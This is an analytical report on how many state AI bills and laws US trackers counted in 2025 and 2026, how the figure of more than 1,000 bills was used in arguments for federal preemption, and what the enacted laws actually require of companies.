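# How real is the "patchwork" of state AI laws? The disputed counts of bills

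## The claim of 1,000 state AI bills and how it has been used

State legislatures in the United States have passed far more law on artificial intelligence than Congress has. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a public list from the government relations firm MultiState, shows 99 state laws for 2024 alone, when Congress passed none. Since early 2025, AI companies, trade groups and the Trump administration have argued that this activity leaves businesses with a "patchwork" of rules that federal law should override. As evidence, they most often cite a count of more than 1,000 state AI bills in one year. Critics answer that a bill is only a proposal. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) shows that by November 2025, 136 of that year's 1,136 bills (about one in eight) had become law, and only 26 of the 136 placed duties on private companies that build or use AI.

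The dispute over the number of bills matters because the broadest proposed remedy for the patchwork would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws they had already passed, with no federal rules ready to replace them.

### Bills, laws and trackers

A bill is introduced when a legislator files it. Most bills fail in committee. One that survives has to pass both chambers of the legislature (Nebraska has only one) and then go to the governor, who can veto it. A bill that clears that last step is enacted, although its requirements may not take effect for years. Colorado's governor signed SB 205, a broad law against discrimination by automated systems, in May 2024, and legislators later delayed its start until June 2026.

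Two practices in state legislatures inflate counts of introduced bills. Most states hold two-year sessions, so a bill still pending at the end of the first year can carry over to the second, and a tracker may count it again. In New York and several other states, members also file matching bills in both chambers to pass a single law. MultiState counts each New York pair as two bills when introduced and as one law if enacted.

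A tracker is a running list of bills and laws, and whoever keeps it decides what to include. MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly, to include study committees, budget items, self-driving cars, facial recognition and "right to compute" bills, which protect access to computing power and which the industry's allies like. Much of the later argument depends on a narrower class, the private-sector mandate, which is a duty that a law places on a private developer (an organization that builds an AI system) or a private deployer (one that uses an AI system in its business).

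Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws by writing a national standard and forbidding states to depart from it, or by barring states from enforcing their own laws for a period, which is called a moratorium. An executive order cannot do either by itself.

"Patchwork" has three meanings in this debate, and speakers seldom say which they mean. *Volume* means that there are many laws. *Variation* means that laws on the same subject differ. For example, one state might require a chatbot to identify itself at the start of every conversation, while another requires it only when a user asks. A company can satisfy both by following the stricter rule, at some cost. *Conflict* means that a company cannot obey all the laws at once, for example because one state requires a notice that another bans. A count of bills measures only volume, and only of proposed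 laws. Most people who cite the count go on to complain about variation or conflict.

### From 700 bills to 1,000

The 1,000 figure grew out of MultiState's map. In February 2025, Crowdfund Insider's *AI Regulation Said to be "Out of Control"* (2025) reported that the firm had counted 636 state bills and 107 bills in Congress for 2024. The article also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who had written on X that legislators had introduced over 700 bills in less than two months of 2025.

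*How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), submitted as comments to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025, put the count of AI bills at more than 900 by the end of March, compared with 743 in all of 2024. The 743 is the sum of MultiState's 636 state bills and 107 federal bills. The 2024 figure therefore included bills in Congress, and the 2025 figure very likely did too.

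By then, OpenAI had also used the count. On March 13, 2025, its vice president for global affairs, Christopher Lehane, sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025) asked for relief from the "781 and counting" AI-related bills before the states, and in the next sentence called them "this patchwork of regulations". He also described the bills as "proposed", which would mean none was yet a regulation. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress.

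The privacy professionals' association IAPP surveyed the public comments in *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* and found that industry groups frequently cited the same list, MultiState's tracker, which then stood at nearly 800 bills. It added that not all of the bills had requirements for the private sector. At the end of the month, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) repeated the count of 781 bills, described them as pending in state legislatures, and suggested that preemption "could eliminate them instantly", though there is no state law to preempt until a bill passes.

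The total number of AI bills reached 1,000 in April. Frazier and Thierer (2025) put the figure in a headline on May 9 with *1,000 AI Bills*, which urged Congress to preempt state AI laws. Their article is more careful than most of what followed. They described the "vast majority" of the bills, not all of them, as state bills, and wrote that some would fail. They also praised a few of the 1,000, including proposals to study how government uses AI and a right-to-compute law that Montana had just enacted.

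Other counts from the same two weeks were much lower. On May 14 the National Conference of State Legislatures (2025), which opposed preemption, put the session's total at about 550. Two days later The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states’ AI regulations* (2025) reported nearly 600, a figure from the Transparency Coalition, which supports regulating AI. Federal bills can explain only part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from differences in how each tracker defines an AI bill.

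### The moratorium of 2025

By then the number could be used to argue for a proposal in Congress. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had put a ten-year moratorium into that year's budget bill. IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* reported that the text would bar states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The committee approved the budget bill on May 14, voting 30 to 24 along party lines.

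Two members used the count in argument at a subcommittee hearing a week later, transcribed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). John Joyce, delivering Guthrie's statement, said that over 1,000 AI bills had appeared "across the United States" since January, then turned immediately to small businesses "navigating 50 different sets" of rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House task force on AI, said that all thousand were in state legislatures and that their number made the matter urgent. A minute or so later, he argued that large technology companies could cope with "a thousand different State laws" but that two innovators in a garage could not. He may have misspoken in calling the bills laws, but Gross (2025) repeated the error in *Congress begins considering first federal AI regulations*, reporting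 that Obernolte spoke of "more than 1,000 state laws" that states had introduced that year.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the same hearing that about half of the states' proposals dealt with deepfakes. She argued that the bills were more alike, and more modest, than one might assume from the total. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, opposed the moratorium as a giveaway to the tech industry, but she also said that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers.

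The claim also became less precise outside Congress. On June 6, Richards (2025) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that a wave of over a thousand state and local bills "has created a fragmented regulatory landscape", which treats introducing bills as equivalent to enacting them.

The Senate still struck the moratorium from the budget bill on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026) lists Senator Ted Cruz among the moratorium's supporters and Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley among the Republicans who objected on grounds of states' rights. A week after the vote, the law firm Goodwin told clients in *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) that the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 "AI regulatory bills". It said attention now turned to preparing for "these new AI laws",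 though most of the bills never became law.

In September the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large investor in AI startups, used the figure. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, wrote that states had "proposed more than 1,000 AI laws" that year. The sentence is accurate, since a proposed law is a bill, but a hurried reader may think the laws had been enacted. Perault and Ramaswamy also granted that many state laws police harmful uses of AI inside the state and raise no constitutional problem. That month the Consumer Federation of America (2025) answered the general claim by citing a Vanderbilt University database that listed 1,065 state bills active in 2025. The critics therefore accepted that there were about 1,000 bills but disputed that these amounted to a patchwork of laws.

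### The executive order and the White House framework

Late in 2025, House Republican leaders tried again to attach a moratorium to the annual defense bill and failed. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order instead. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found objectionable and to withhold certain broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones. He asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to displace state rules under their existing powers. He also told his advisers to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centers and states' own purchase and use of AI.

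The White House published its framework for that standard in March 2026. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, defended it by saying that fifty states were "going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 AI-related bills. Hayden (2026), a critic, quotes these remarks in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, and takes Sacks to have meant bills introduced that year. If so, his figure was well above the National Conference of State Legislatures' count for 2026, which the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) gave that same month as just over 800, from 44 states and the District of Columbia. A broader tracker could well have reached 1,200 by then. The figure is also close to MultiState's total for 2025.

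Hayden calls preemption a normal part of American law but objects to the breadth of what the industry has sought. This makes his complaint about the numbers harder to dismiss as partisan.

### The case for a single federal rule

The industry's argument does not depend on the count, and is stronger without it. Part of the argument is that state laws burden small firms more, because reading a statute, documenting a system and hiring an auditor cost roughly the same whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand, and the work repeats wherever the rules differ. Marc Bhargava, an investor at General Catalyst, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that big technology companies have "buildings full of lawyers" and would manage state by state, while startups would not. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, which found that profits fell 12 percent at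 small companies and less than 5 percent at large ones. The study supports the claim that regulation weighs more on small firms, but is weaker support for the claim about patchworks, because the GDPR is one text for the whole European Union.

The industry also objects that one large state can set rules for everybody. Trump raised the same worry when he said that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), applies to models "deployed" in New York. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a developer in Seattle could therefore be liable because somebody else used its model in a New York product. They contrast this with a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's welfare standards for pork. Farmers who disliked those standards could keep separate herds or stop selling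 in California, but the developer of an open model, which anyone may download, cannot control where it ends up.

This complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's complaint about fifty directions. If the strictest state in effect sets the national rule, a company has one rule to follow, perhaps a harsh one, and differences among the other forty-nine states matter less. The two complaints are consistent only where different states are strictest on different subjects. The objection to one state's reach would be just as strong if that state had passed the only AI law in the country.

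Pending bills do matter as a source of uncertainty. Obernolte told the hearing that investors making billion-dollar decisions need to know the rules will last. Frazier and Thierer point to open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions", and to bills that define "developer" and "deployer" differently. A company planning a product for next year has to guess which of these bills will pass and how courts will read them. Some Democrats share the concern. When Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's AI law, he warned that varied state rules would "tamper innovation and deter competition" and asked Congress for a national approach. Still, the total number of bills is a crude measure of this risk. By MultiState's estimate, fewer than 15 percent of state bills on any subject become law, and the AI total includes many that would not worry investors. Neither Obernolte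 nor Frazier and Thierer estimated how much the uncertainty had reduced investment.

### Federal preemption in 2026

Six months after the executive order, Congress had not passed a preemption law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report of June 14, reported that a bipartisan draft in the House had drawn "withering criticism" from key members of both parties. The White House had shown no sign of suing a state over an AI law or withholding money from one. States had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, including some by Republicans.

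One of those bills, then awaiting the Illinois governor's decision, required developers of large AI models to hire independent auditors. It became law in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York opened registration in November for the developers its own law covers. Both laws are due to take effect at the start of 2027.

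## How many bills and laws the trackers count

Published counts of state AI legislation for 2025 range from 56 to 1,208 bills and from 6 to 219 laws. The trackers' rules differ enough that they could produce these gaps even if every count were accurate.

### The counts for 2025

The broadest lists are meant to include every bill that touches AI. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports year-end totals of 1,208 bills and 144 laws. Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab keeps another broad list, built mainly from LegiScan, a database of legislative records. In *Debunking The Deregulators*, Winters and Weiland (2025) used this list for the Consumer Federation of America's count of 1,065 bills, and found that 219 had become law by August.

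*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Brennen directs, counted 159 AI laws for 2025. The center counts laws on data centers separately, and found 37 that year. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives totals of more than 1,000 bills and roughly 100 laws for 2025. The Transparency Coalition (2025) had counted nearly 600 bills and 73 laws by late October.

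Other lists cover only bills that would affect companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts 210 bills, 20 of them "enrolled or enacted" (a bill is enrolled once both chambers have passed it). It leaves out hundreds of others that mention AI only in passing, amend criminal codes, support workforce training or set up task forces. Yet IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of 589 private-sector AI bills for the same year, almost three times as many. IAPP's own list, the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024), is the shortest of all.

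| Tracker | Rule of inclusion | Date of count | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything AI-related, broadly defined | November 21, 2025 | 1,136 | 136 |
| MultiState | Same | End of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| Vanderbilt, via Winters and Weiland | AI bills active in 2025 | August 11, 2025 | 1,065 | 219 |
| New York University, via Brennen | AI laws, with data centers apart | End of 2025 | Not given | 159 (plus 37 on data centers) |
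| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | AI-related bills | Full year | Over 1,000 | About 100 |
| Transparency Coalition | AI-related bills | Late October 2025 | Nearly 600 | 73 |
| National Conference of State Legislatures, via IAPP | Private-sector AI bills | Full year | 589 | Not given |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private developers or deployers | October 2025 | 210 | 20 (enrolled or enacted) |
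| IAPP, via Winters and Weiland | Private-sector bills that apply across industries | July 2025 | 56 | 6 (some from 2024) |

Vanderbilt's count of 219 laws is an outlier. It is 83 higher than MultiState's count three months later, although Vanderbilt tracked slightly fewer bills. Winters and Weiland cite it to show that "very few" AI bills became law, even though it is the highest count of laws in the table.

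### How MultiState and IAPP build their lists

MultiState tracks hundreds of thousands of bills for hundreds of clients, who care about AI for different reasons. It sorts the bills into dozens of AI subtopics, and its public total combines them all. The total therefore includes items that seem out of place in a count of regulations, such as funding for AI education or "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies try out products under relaxed rules. This breadth suits lobbyists, who would rather skim an irrelevant bill than miss a relevant one. MultiState itself treats the growing total as a sign of how much AI interests policymakers, a more modest interpretation than the industry's.

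IAPP keeps its list for people who advise companies on compliance. It excludes sectoral bills, such as those on health insurance or schools, and bills that bind only government. The remaining bills apply to private organizations across industries and cover various types of AI system. By October 6, 2025, IAPP listed seven enacted laws in four states: three in California, two in Utah and one each in Colorado and Texas. Colorado's law dates from 2024, so the list includes laws from more than one year.

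The filter also removes laws that are very important to particular companies. New York passed a law in 2025 on companion chatbots, which are designed to hold a continuing, human-like relationship with the user. The law requires operators to have a protocol for users who talk of harming themselves. IAPP's list includes no New York laws. IAPP's *US state AI legislation* acknowledges that the tracker leaves out some state activity on particular sectors and on deepfakes. IAPP also applies the filter a little unevenly. It describes a law as narrow if its thresholds reach only a handful of companies, yet it lists California's SB 53, whose main duties fall on large developers of frontier models.

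So a critic who quotes IAPP's seven laws understates what companies face, much as an industry group that quotes MultiState's 1,208 bills overstates it.

### Dates, pairs and carry-overs

Even under a fixed rule, the total depends on when the counting stops. Seven states were still in session when MultiState published its November figures, and by the end of the year it had added 72 bills and eight laws, including New York's RAISE Act. The firm also keeps revising its totals. Its live page gives 145 laws for 2025, and its figure for 2024 is either 634 or 635 bills, depending on where it appears. Its 2025 list also includes two Virginia laws that the governor signed in 2024, because they belonged to the state's 2025 session.

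Paired bills can make New York's passage rate look lower, but they have little effect on the national rate. MultiState merges the state's pairs only after they become law, so New York's apparent passage rate would be 50 percent even if every paired bill there passed. Removing, say, 60 duplicates from the 1,208 bills would raise the national rate only from 11.9 to 12.5 percent.

Carry-over bills can distort a comparison between years more. MultiState notes that 44 states entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, and that 23 of them let bills carry over. Figures for bills on all subjects show how large the effect could be. *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026), written for the legislative-tracking company FiscalNote, lists 5,326 New York bills introduced in 2026 alone, but 16,078 in its comparison of multi-year sessions. For Massachusetts the two figures are 2,110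 and 9,957. A tracker that counts every live bill will therefore report far more for the second year than one that counts only new filings.

Budget bills affect the number of laws more than the number of proposals, since legislatures have to pass budgets. In a 2026 session limited largely to spending measures, Arkansas enacted 176 of 182 bills. A tracker that includes a budget because one line pays for AI training is adding a bill that was almost certain to become law. This may partly explain Vanderbilt's high figure, though a database that picks up passing mentions of AI in other laws would also produce a high count.

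### How often AI bills pass

MultiState's November analysis counts 136 laws out of 1,136 bills and gives the share enacted as 10 percent, but those counts work out to 12 percent, as do the year-end figures. The share is also about 12 percent in the Transparency Coalition's numbers and 9 or 10 percent in the Future of Privacy Forum's, so these trackers agree much more closely on the rate than on the totals. Vanderbilt is again the exception, at 21 percent. Rates of 9 to 12 percent are not unusual for state legislation, since MultiState puts the average for all bills below 15 percent.

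In 2024, states enacted 99 of the 635 bills MultiState counted, or 16 percent. From 2024 to 2025, the number of bills nearly doubled, while the number of laws rose by 45 percent. Measuring the growth of regulation by introduced bills therefore gives roughly twice the true increase, even under MultiState's broad definition of an AI law.

Passage rates also vary widely by type of bill. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* reports that 68 of 301 deepfake bills became law (23 percent), against nine of 83 bills on health care (11 percent). In Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, the most successful group was "responsible governance", which mostly concerns how government runs its own operations, with 44 of 114 bills passed. A running tally in Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* shows only two laws from 31 bills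 on the transparency of generative AI, and two from 29 on automated decisions and high-risk AI. These numbers are small and the count is unfinished, but they suggest that the bills AI companies worry about most are among the least likely to pass.

A bill's chance of passing also depends on the state. In the 2026 FiscalNote figures, which cover all subjects, Colorado enacted 70 percent of its bills and Minnesota 1 percent. This complicates one of Winters and Weiland's better-known points, that 62 percent of the AI laws in Vanderbilt's database came from states that Trump won in 2024. Three of the leading states they name are North Dakota, Montana and Utah, whose legislatures enact around half of the bills introduced. The total may reflect how readily those legislatures pass bills more than an appetite for regulating AI.

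*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, a study by Khan, Akengin and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, analyzed 1,419 AI bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. It used a two-stage "hurdle" model to identify what predicts whether a bill reaches a floor vote, which most never do, and then what predicts whether it is enacted. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to reaching a floor vote, and agreement across party lines was the decisive factor in enactment. States enacted AI laws at eight times the federal rate. An earlier study of Congress, *From Proposals to Enactment*, found that only 4.23 percent of federal AI bills reached any final outcome.

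Khan and colleagues' result on parties should be read with caution. Brennen found sponsors from both parties on only 32 percent of the AI laws enacted in 2025 and 31 percent of those enacted in the first half of 2026. If cross-party support decides enactment, it must often take a form other than sponsorship, such as floor votes. Khan and colleagues' study is also observational, and legislators may join a bill because they expect it to pass. Its 1,419 bills over ten years are fewer than MultiState counted in 2024 and 2025 together, so it covers a narrower class of bill, for which the odds of enactment may differ.

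### The count in 2026

The number of bills introduced kept rising. A copy of MultiState's tracker at the Longterm Wiki shows 1,561 bills in 45 states by March 2026, nearly double the National Conference of State Legislatures' count for that month. If MultiState's figure includes bills held over from 2025, part of the increase comes from counting the same bills twice. But Justine Gluck, the Future of Privacy Forum's policy director, told the Associated Press in June that states had introduced more bills than the year before, according to ABC News.

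Enactments, however, fell, at least in the first half of the year. Brennen counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. He suggests that pressure from Washington may have kept some states from acting. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota also hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for as many as four of the ten missing states. California had not enacted an AI law by July but passed several later in the year.

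The latest total appears in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026), a review on his personal blog dated November 25. It cites the National Conference of State Legislatures for 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted, a passage rate of 18 percent. The 280 is hard to reconcile with the other counts. It is more than two and a half times Brennen's figure for July, when most legislatures had already finished for the year. California's late laws cannot plausibly account for the difference, so most of it probably comes from a broader definition of an AI law. Comparing 280 with another tracker's total for 2025 would show a surge in lawmaking that may not have happened.

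### The burden of bills that fail

Defenders of the large numbers reasonably reply that a bill can cost a company money without passing, because someone has to read it, judge its chances and perhaps lobby against it. FiscalNote's report describes the volume of introductions as a "workload map" for the staff who deal with government. Failed bills also come back. California's governor vetoed a frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, won passage of SB 53 a year later. A company that ignored SB 1047 because it had failed would have been badly prepared for SB 53.

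The raw total of bills is a poor measure of the burden on companies, though the burden is real. Companies share the cost of monitoring, since one tracking firm serves hundreds of clients and law firms publish free summaries. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), for example, covers bills that could affect private developers and deployers and leaves out those on government use, education, deepfakes and several other subjects. After similar filtering, the Future of Privacy Forum tracked 210 bills in 2025, a sixth of MultiState's total. Even FiscalNote, which sells monitoring, advises clients to filter heavily in states such as New Jersey and Minnesota, where few bills pass.

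The text of a new bill is also an unreliable guide to what a company will eventually have to do. Texas's AI law drew attention as a sweeping proposal, but legislators removed many of its requirements for private companies before passing it. A company that spent money early to comply with the original version would have wasted some of it.

Monitoring of state AI bills would continue under federal preemption, because states could still file them and the White House has proposed leaving child safety to the states. Legislators often treat chatbots as a child safety issue, and chatbots were the busiest area of state AI lawmaking in 2026, with more than 100 companion chatbot bills by July.

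Some industry groups now put less weight on the number of bills. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, concludes that for chatbot bills, "the volume matters less than the requirements and prohibitions" in them. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, attributes compliance costs to differing definitions, obligations and enforcement standards.

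### What a total cannot measure

A tally gives every law the same weight. Mississippi's law on an AI study task force counts as one law in MultiState's total, and so does SB 53. The total also includes Montana's right-to-compute law, which restrains regulation, and Utah's SB 332, which mainly postponed the expiry of an existing AI law.

Annual totals are also a poor measure of how much law is in force. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025), a law firm's running list, had just over 160 state AI laws from all years in December 2025, while MultiState's figures for 2024 and 2025 alone add up to 243. Orrick's count is lower even though it includes general privacy statutes such as the Nebraska Data Privacy Act, which can bind a company that uses AI whether or not a tracker counts it as an AI law.

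Most importantly, a count of laws doesn't show how similar they are. If a state copies its neighbor's statute word for word, the count rises by one, but a company's duties may hardly change. Fourteen states enacted laws on companion chatbots or something similar in the first half of 2026, and Brennen reports that most of these laws build on the two that California and New York passed in 2025. How much harder the new laws make a chatbot company's job depends on where they differ from those two.

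## What the enacted laws require

Most of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 impose no duties on companies that build or use AI. Analysts who have sorted the bills and laws by content agree on this, including one who opposes much of what the states are doing. They disagree about how many laws do impose duties, and some laws they classify as narrow have a broad reach.

### Sorting the bills

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the "1,000+" bills in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* (2025), written during the fight over the moratorium. He estimated that roughly 40 percent were not really about AI and that roughly 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers, which leaves about 60 bills in every 1,000. He thought that at most 40 or so a year mattered for frontier model development, and that the vast majority of those would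 fail.

Adler based his percentages on his own reading of bills and on other people's analysis, and he presents them as rough. The 90 percent figure concerns only developers, so it would include a bill that regulates how hospitals or employers use AI but imposes no requirements on developers, however heavy the burden on the hospital or employer.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, has warned about state AI laws since 2024, yet he arrived at a similar number. In *What's up with the States?* (2025), an issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that only "several dozen" of the thousand bills were substantively regulatory. He dismissed most of the others as procedural, or as deepfake bills that often duplicate existing law.

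Whether a bill is "really about AI" depends on the definition used. CAID (2026), which keeps a tracker of state AI legislation, lists 108 AI-related bills in Colorado, but AI is the primary subject of only 38. That leaves 65 percent that are not mainly about AI, compared with Adler's 40 percent. However, CAID intends its wider category for bills that deal with AI in substance. It checked its search terms against about 650 bills that people had classified by hand, and dropped 36 terms, such as "token" and "temperature", that were too common in unrelated bills. So a bill can have another main subject and still matter to a company that uses AI.

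ACLU (2026) describes a joint project with Brown University that used computational methods to track trends over time and across states in 1,804 state and federal bills filed between 2023 and mid-April 2025. Most of those bills never became law, so the best evidence of what companies have to do comes from people who read the enacted laws.

### The 136 laws of 2025

MultiState's November 2025 breakdown is the most detailed. It assigns each of the year's 136 laws to a single group, then divides the private-sector mandates by whom they bind and how widely they apply.

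| What the law mainly does | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 | 48% |
| Regulates only government's use of AI | 19 | 14% |
| Contains no mandate | 26 | 19% |
| Binds private developers, broadly | 4 | 3% |
| Binds private developers, narrowly | 6 | 4% |
| Binds private deployers, broadly | 1 | 1% |
| Binds private deployers, narrowly | 15 | 11% |

The proportions changed little when MultiState updated the count at the end of the year. Of 144 laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 with government use and 28 with private companies, and 27 contained no mandate.

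Deepfake laws mostly punish the person who makes or spreads a fake image, or let the victim sue. In a memo covering three years of laws, Hayden found that those on deepfakes deal mainly with child sexual abuse material, sexual images of adults and political advertising. In Minnesota, a candidate whose campaign breaks the political deepfake law must give up the nomination or the office. Texas's SB 441 is less typical because it binds companies. According to MultiState, it requires AI apps and websites that host deepfakes to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

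The laws on government use mainly burden officials. California's SB 524 requires police agencies to disclose whether they used AI to write all or part of a report. Texas passed separate laws that require AI training for certain state employees and an inventory of the state's AI systems. A company that sells report-writing software to the police may have to adapt it, but the legal duty falls on the agency. Other laws contain no mandate, such as one in Connecticut that allows the testing of self-driving vehicles.

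Maine's LD 1727 is a simple disclosure law. A business may not use a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to believe it is human, unless the business clearly discloses that it is not. Most companies can comply with a line of text on the screen. Utah's rule is more complicated. Some licensed professionals, such as mental health providers, have to volunteer that a customer is dealing with AI, while telemarketers and others have to say so only when asked.

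Five of the 15 narrow laws on deployers concern health care. Nebraska's LB 77 covers utilization review, in which an insurer or its agent decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. The reviewer may not deny, delay or change care based solely on an AI algorithm, but insurers can still use AI as part of the review. Maryland's law also requires audits and performance reviews. Hayden counted at least seven states that had passed similar restrictions since 2023.

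### Texas's broad law and what legislators removed

Only five of the 136 laws apply broadly to private developers or deployers, and three of those are Californian. SB 53 covers frontier models. AB 316 stops a company being sued from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. From 2027, AB 853 will bar platforms from knowingly offering AI generators that omit required hidden labels from their output. Utah's SB 332 is also among the five.

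The fifth is Texas's HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. It began as one of the bills modeled on Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. Ball estimates that such bills had appeared in nearly 20 states by early 2025, before they failed almost everywhere. Texas passed its bill, but MultiState reports that legislators first changed many of the private-sector mandates to apply only to government. State agencies, for example, must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

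The remaining rules for private companies are mostly prohibitions. Nobody may use AI to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, to infringe constitutional rights, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. The discrimination rule requires intent, so worse results for one group are not enough on their own to prove a violation. Hayden adds that the law limits the use of biometric data, such as face scans, to train AI for certain commercial purposes. It also gives companies a defense if they fix a violation or otherwise comply with the law's governance requirements. HB 149 is broad in coverage but not especially burdensome, because few companies would have planned to do most of what it prohibits.

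### Three years of laws

Hayden analyzed 276 laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. He took them from the lists of the National Conference of State Legislatures and MultiState, added a few from the Future of Privacy Forum, and left out laws on self-driving vehicles. He found that only 33 of the laws, or 12 percent, had rules specific to developers or deployers, and these came from just 12 states. The largest categories were government use and task forces (85 laws), deepfakes (82) and consumer protection (69). A law can appear in more than one category, so the main categories add up to 387.

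Hayden's figure of 33 is probably too low. His consumer protection category contains 69 laws in 28 states, including an Illinois law that forbids employers that use predictive software from discriminating by race or by zip code as a proxy for race. Those employers are deployers by any ordinary definition. MultiState counted 26 private-sector laws in 13 states from 2025 alone, one more state than Hayden found in three years. He may have applied a stricter test, but his count of 12 states is not a firm boundary.

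Hayden also argues that the laws reveal a consensus, because states keep addressing the same concerns, such as human control over important decisions and the safety of children. States do share these concerns, which undercuts David Sacks's description of fifty states going in fifty directions. But this is weaker evidence about how hard it is to comply, since two states can both worry about insurers and still write different rules for them. Hayden acknowledges that definitions and language vary.

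### Problems with the categories

MultiState acknowledges that a small share of its 65 deepfake laws bind websites. SB 441 is one of them, but it is not among the 26 private-sector mandates. If one in ten of the deepfake laws binds websites, counting them would raise the number of laws that bind companies from 26 to about 32, or 24 percent of the total.

The private-sector list also wrongly includes some laws. New Mexico's HB 178 requires the state board of nursing to write standards for AI but leaves the actual duties to the board. Colorado's SB 143 governs facial recognition in schools, and Utah's SB 332 postpones an expiry date. These laws roughly offset the website laws missing from the list, so "about one in five" is a fair estimate for 2025.

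The deepfake total is less stable. MultiState's figure went from 68 in an earlier count to 65 in November and 67 at the end of the year. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025*, by University of Florida students Palacios Figueroa, Bryant and colleagues, uses data from the National Conference of State Legislatures and has a much lower count, with 18 laws on biometrics and deepfakes together in the 14 leading states. The lowest-ranked of those states passed one law each, so the list is unlikely to be missing many. The most likely explanation for the gap is that MultiState includes many amendments to criminal codes that the other list leaves out. Excluding those amendments lowers the total and raises the share of laws that bind companies, without changing any company's duties.

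The word "narrow" can also be misleading. MultiState uses it for laws limited to one economic area or profession, but Maine's chatbot law applies to any business that uses a chatbot to deal with consumers. California's AB 325, which restricts pricing algorithms that competitors share, is not limited to one industry either.

Ball makes a stronger version of this objection. He finds the laws on AI and mental health in Illinois and Nevada, both on MultiState's narrow list, much more alarming than SB 53. Illinois's HB 1806 forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy to include services "designed to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health. Ball asks what a general chatbot should do when a user says he feels lonely and wants help with his mood. On his reading, the company would have to refuse,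 and might have to monitor users' conversations to make sure it always did. A court might well decide that a general-purpose chatbot is not "designed" for therapy. Until one does, a company's lawyers have to take the wider reading seriously, so a single clause in a narrow law could affect a product that millions of people use.

One broad statute with audits and reporting duties may cost a company more to comply with than fifty laws against things it never intended to do. Any one company is also subject to fewer than the 26 laws on MultiState's 2025 private-sector list. California's rule that food delivery apps must let customers reach a human being, for example, doesn't apply to a health insurer. California supplied eight of the 26 laws, and 37 states added none. Laws from other years bring in more states, but nothing in these studies suggests the "50 different regulatory frameworks" that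 Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to plan for.

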